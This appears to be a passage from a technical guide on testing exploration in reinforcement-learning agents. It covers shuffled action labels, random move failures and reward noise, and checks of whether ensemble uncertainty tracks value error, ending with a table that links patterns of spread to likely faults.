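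To test an agent with **shuffled action labels**, the builder can run the same grid twice, once with action 1 always meaning "right" and once with the labels assigned at random in each cell. An agent that does well only in the first version has linked actions across cells by their number, as Bayesian Deep Q-Networks do. Flennerhag and colleagues shuffled the labels at every level of a binary tree up to 250 levels deep, and TDU still improved on Bootstrapped DQN.

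**Making moves fail at random**, with probability 1/N, reveals agents that treat the transitions they have seen as certain, or whose uncertainty estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. Regret is a better measure than raw reward in this test, because even the best policy now often fails. A separate run should add noise to the rewards and keep the moves deterministic. If the agent opens the chest once, gets a poor result and never returns, the noise variance it assumes is too low. If it keeps returning to actions with noisy rewards after thousands of tries, it is treating noise as a lack of knowledge.

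**The builder can check whether the critic's predicted uncertainty matches its real value error.** As in the test for false rewards, the builder freezes the policy, measures actual returns from a set of states, and compares the critic's errors with its predicted uncertainty. The set must include states the agent rarely visits, because uncertainty estimates can track error in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports such a failure in ensembles that predict what will happen next in an environment. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when the agent followed its usual policy, but only 0.03 when it acted at random.

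The number of steps ahead can also distort this check. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), which also concerns predictions of what happens next, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 one step ahead and about 0.2 at 11 to 15 steps. Pooling all the steps made disagreement look like a better predictor of error than it was, because both grow with the number of steps. The step count alone ranked the errors just as well. For values, the builder should therefore compare only states with the same number of decisions left.

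Even a perfect uncertainty estimate has no correlation with the errors if all the test states are equally uncertain, so a low correlation is not always a fault. It helps to sort the states into groups by predicted variance and compare each group's average squared error with the predicted variance. If the error is much larger than predicted in unfamiliar states, the uncertainty has collapsed. If the predicted uncertainty is about the same everywhere but the errors differ, the prior may be leaking into the targets.

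Throughout training, the builder should record how much the sampled values differ at the first state, at a few states along the path, and at the uncertain action. If that action is the only unknown and moves are reliable, the spread should be similar at all of these points. It should stay high until the agent tries the action, then shrink roughly as 1/√n over n tries if the reward is noisy, or almost at once if it is not. The place where this pattern breaks narrows down the fault.

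| Spread and behaviour | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low at the uncertain action before the agent has tried it | The members have become alike, or the prior is too small or too smooth |
| High at the uncertain action, low at the first state | All members share one target, the target leaves out the prior, or the agent has made too few updates |
| High at the first state, but the agent never sets out | The critic is pessimistic, or the actor has stopped adapting |
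| High at the first state, but the agent turns back halfway | The agent makes a new draw in every state, or its draws for different states are independent |
| Still high after many tries | The prior is leaking into the targets, or the noise variance is too high |

For agents such as DEVOTE that propagate a bonus backward instead of sampled values, the builder can track the bonus at the same points. The spread of DEVOTE's base values would be misleading because its base network gives only one value for each action.
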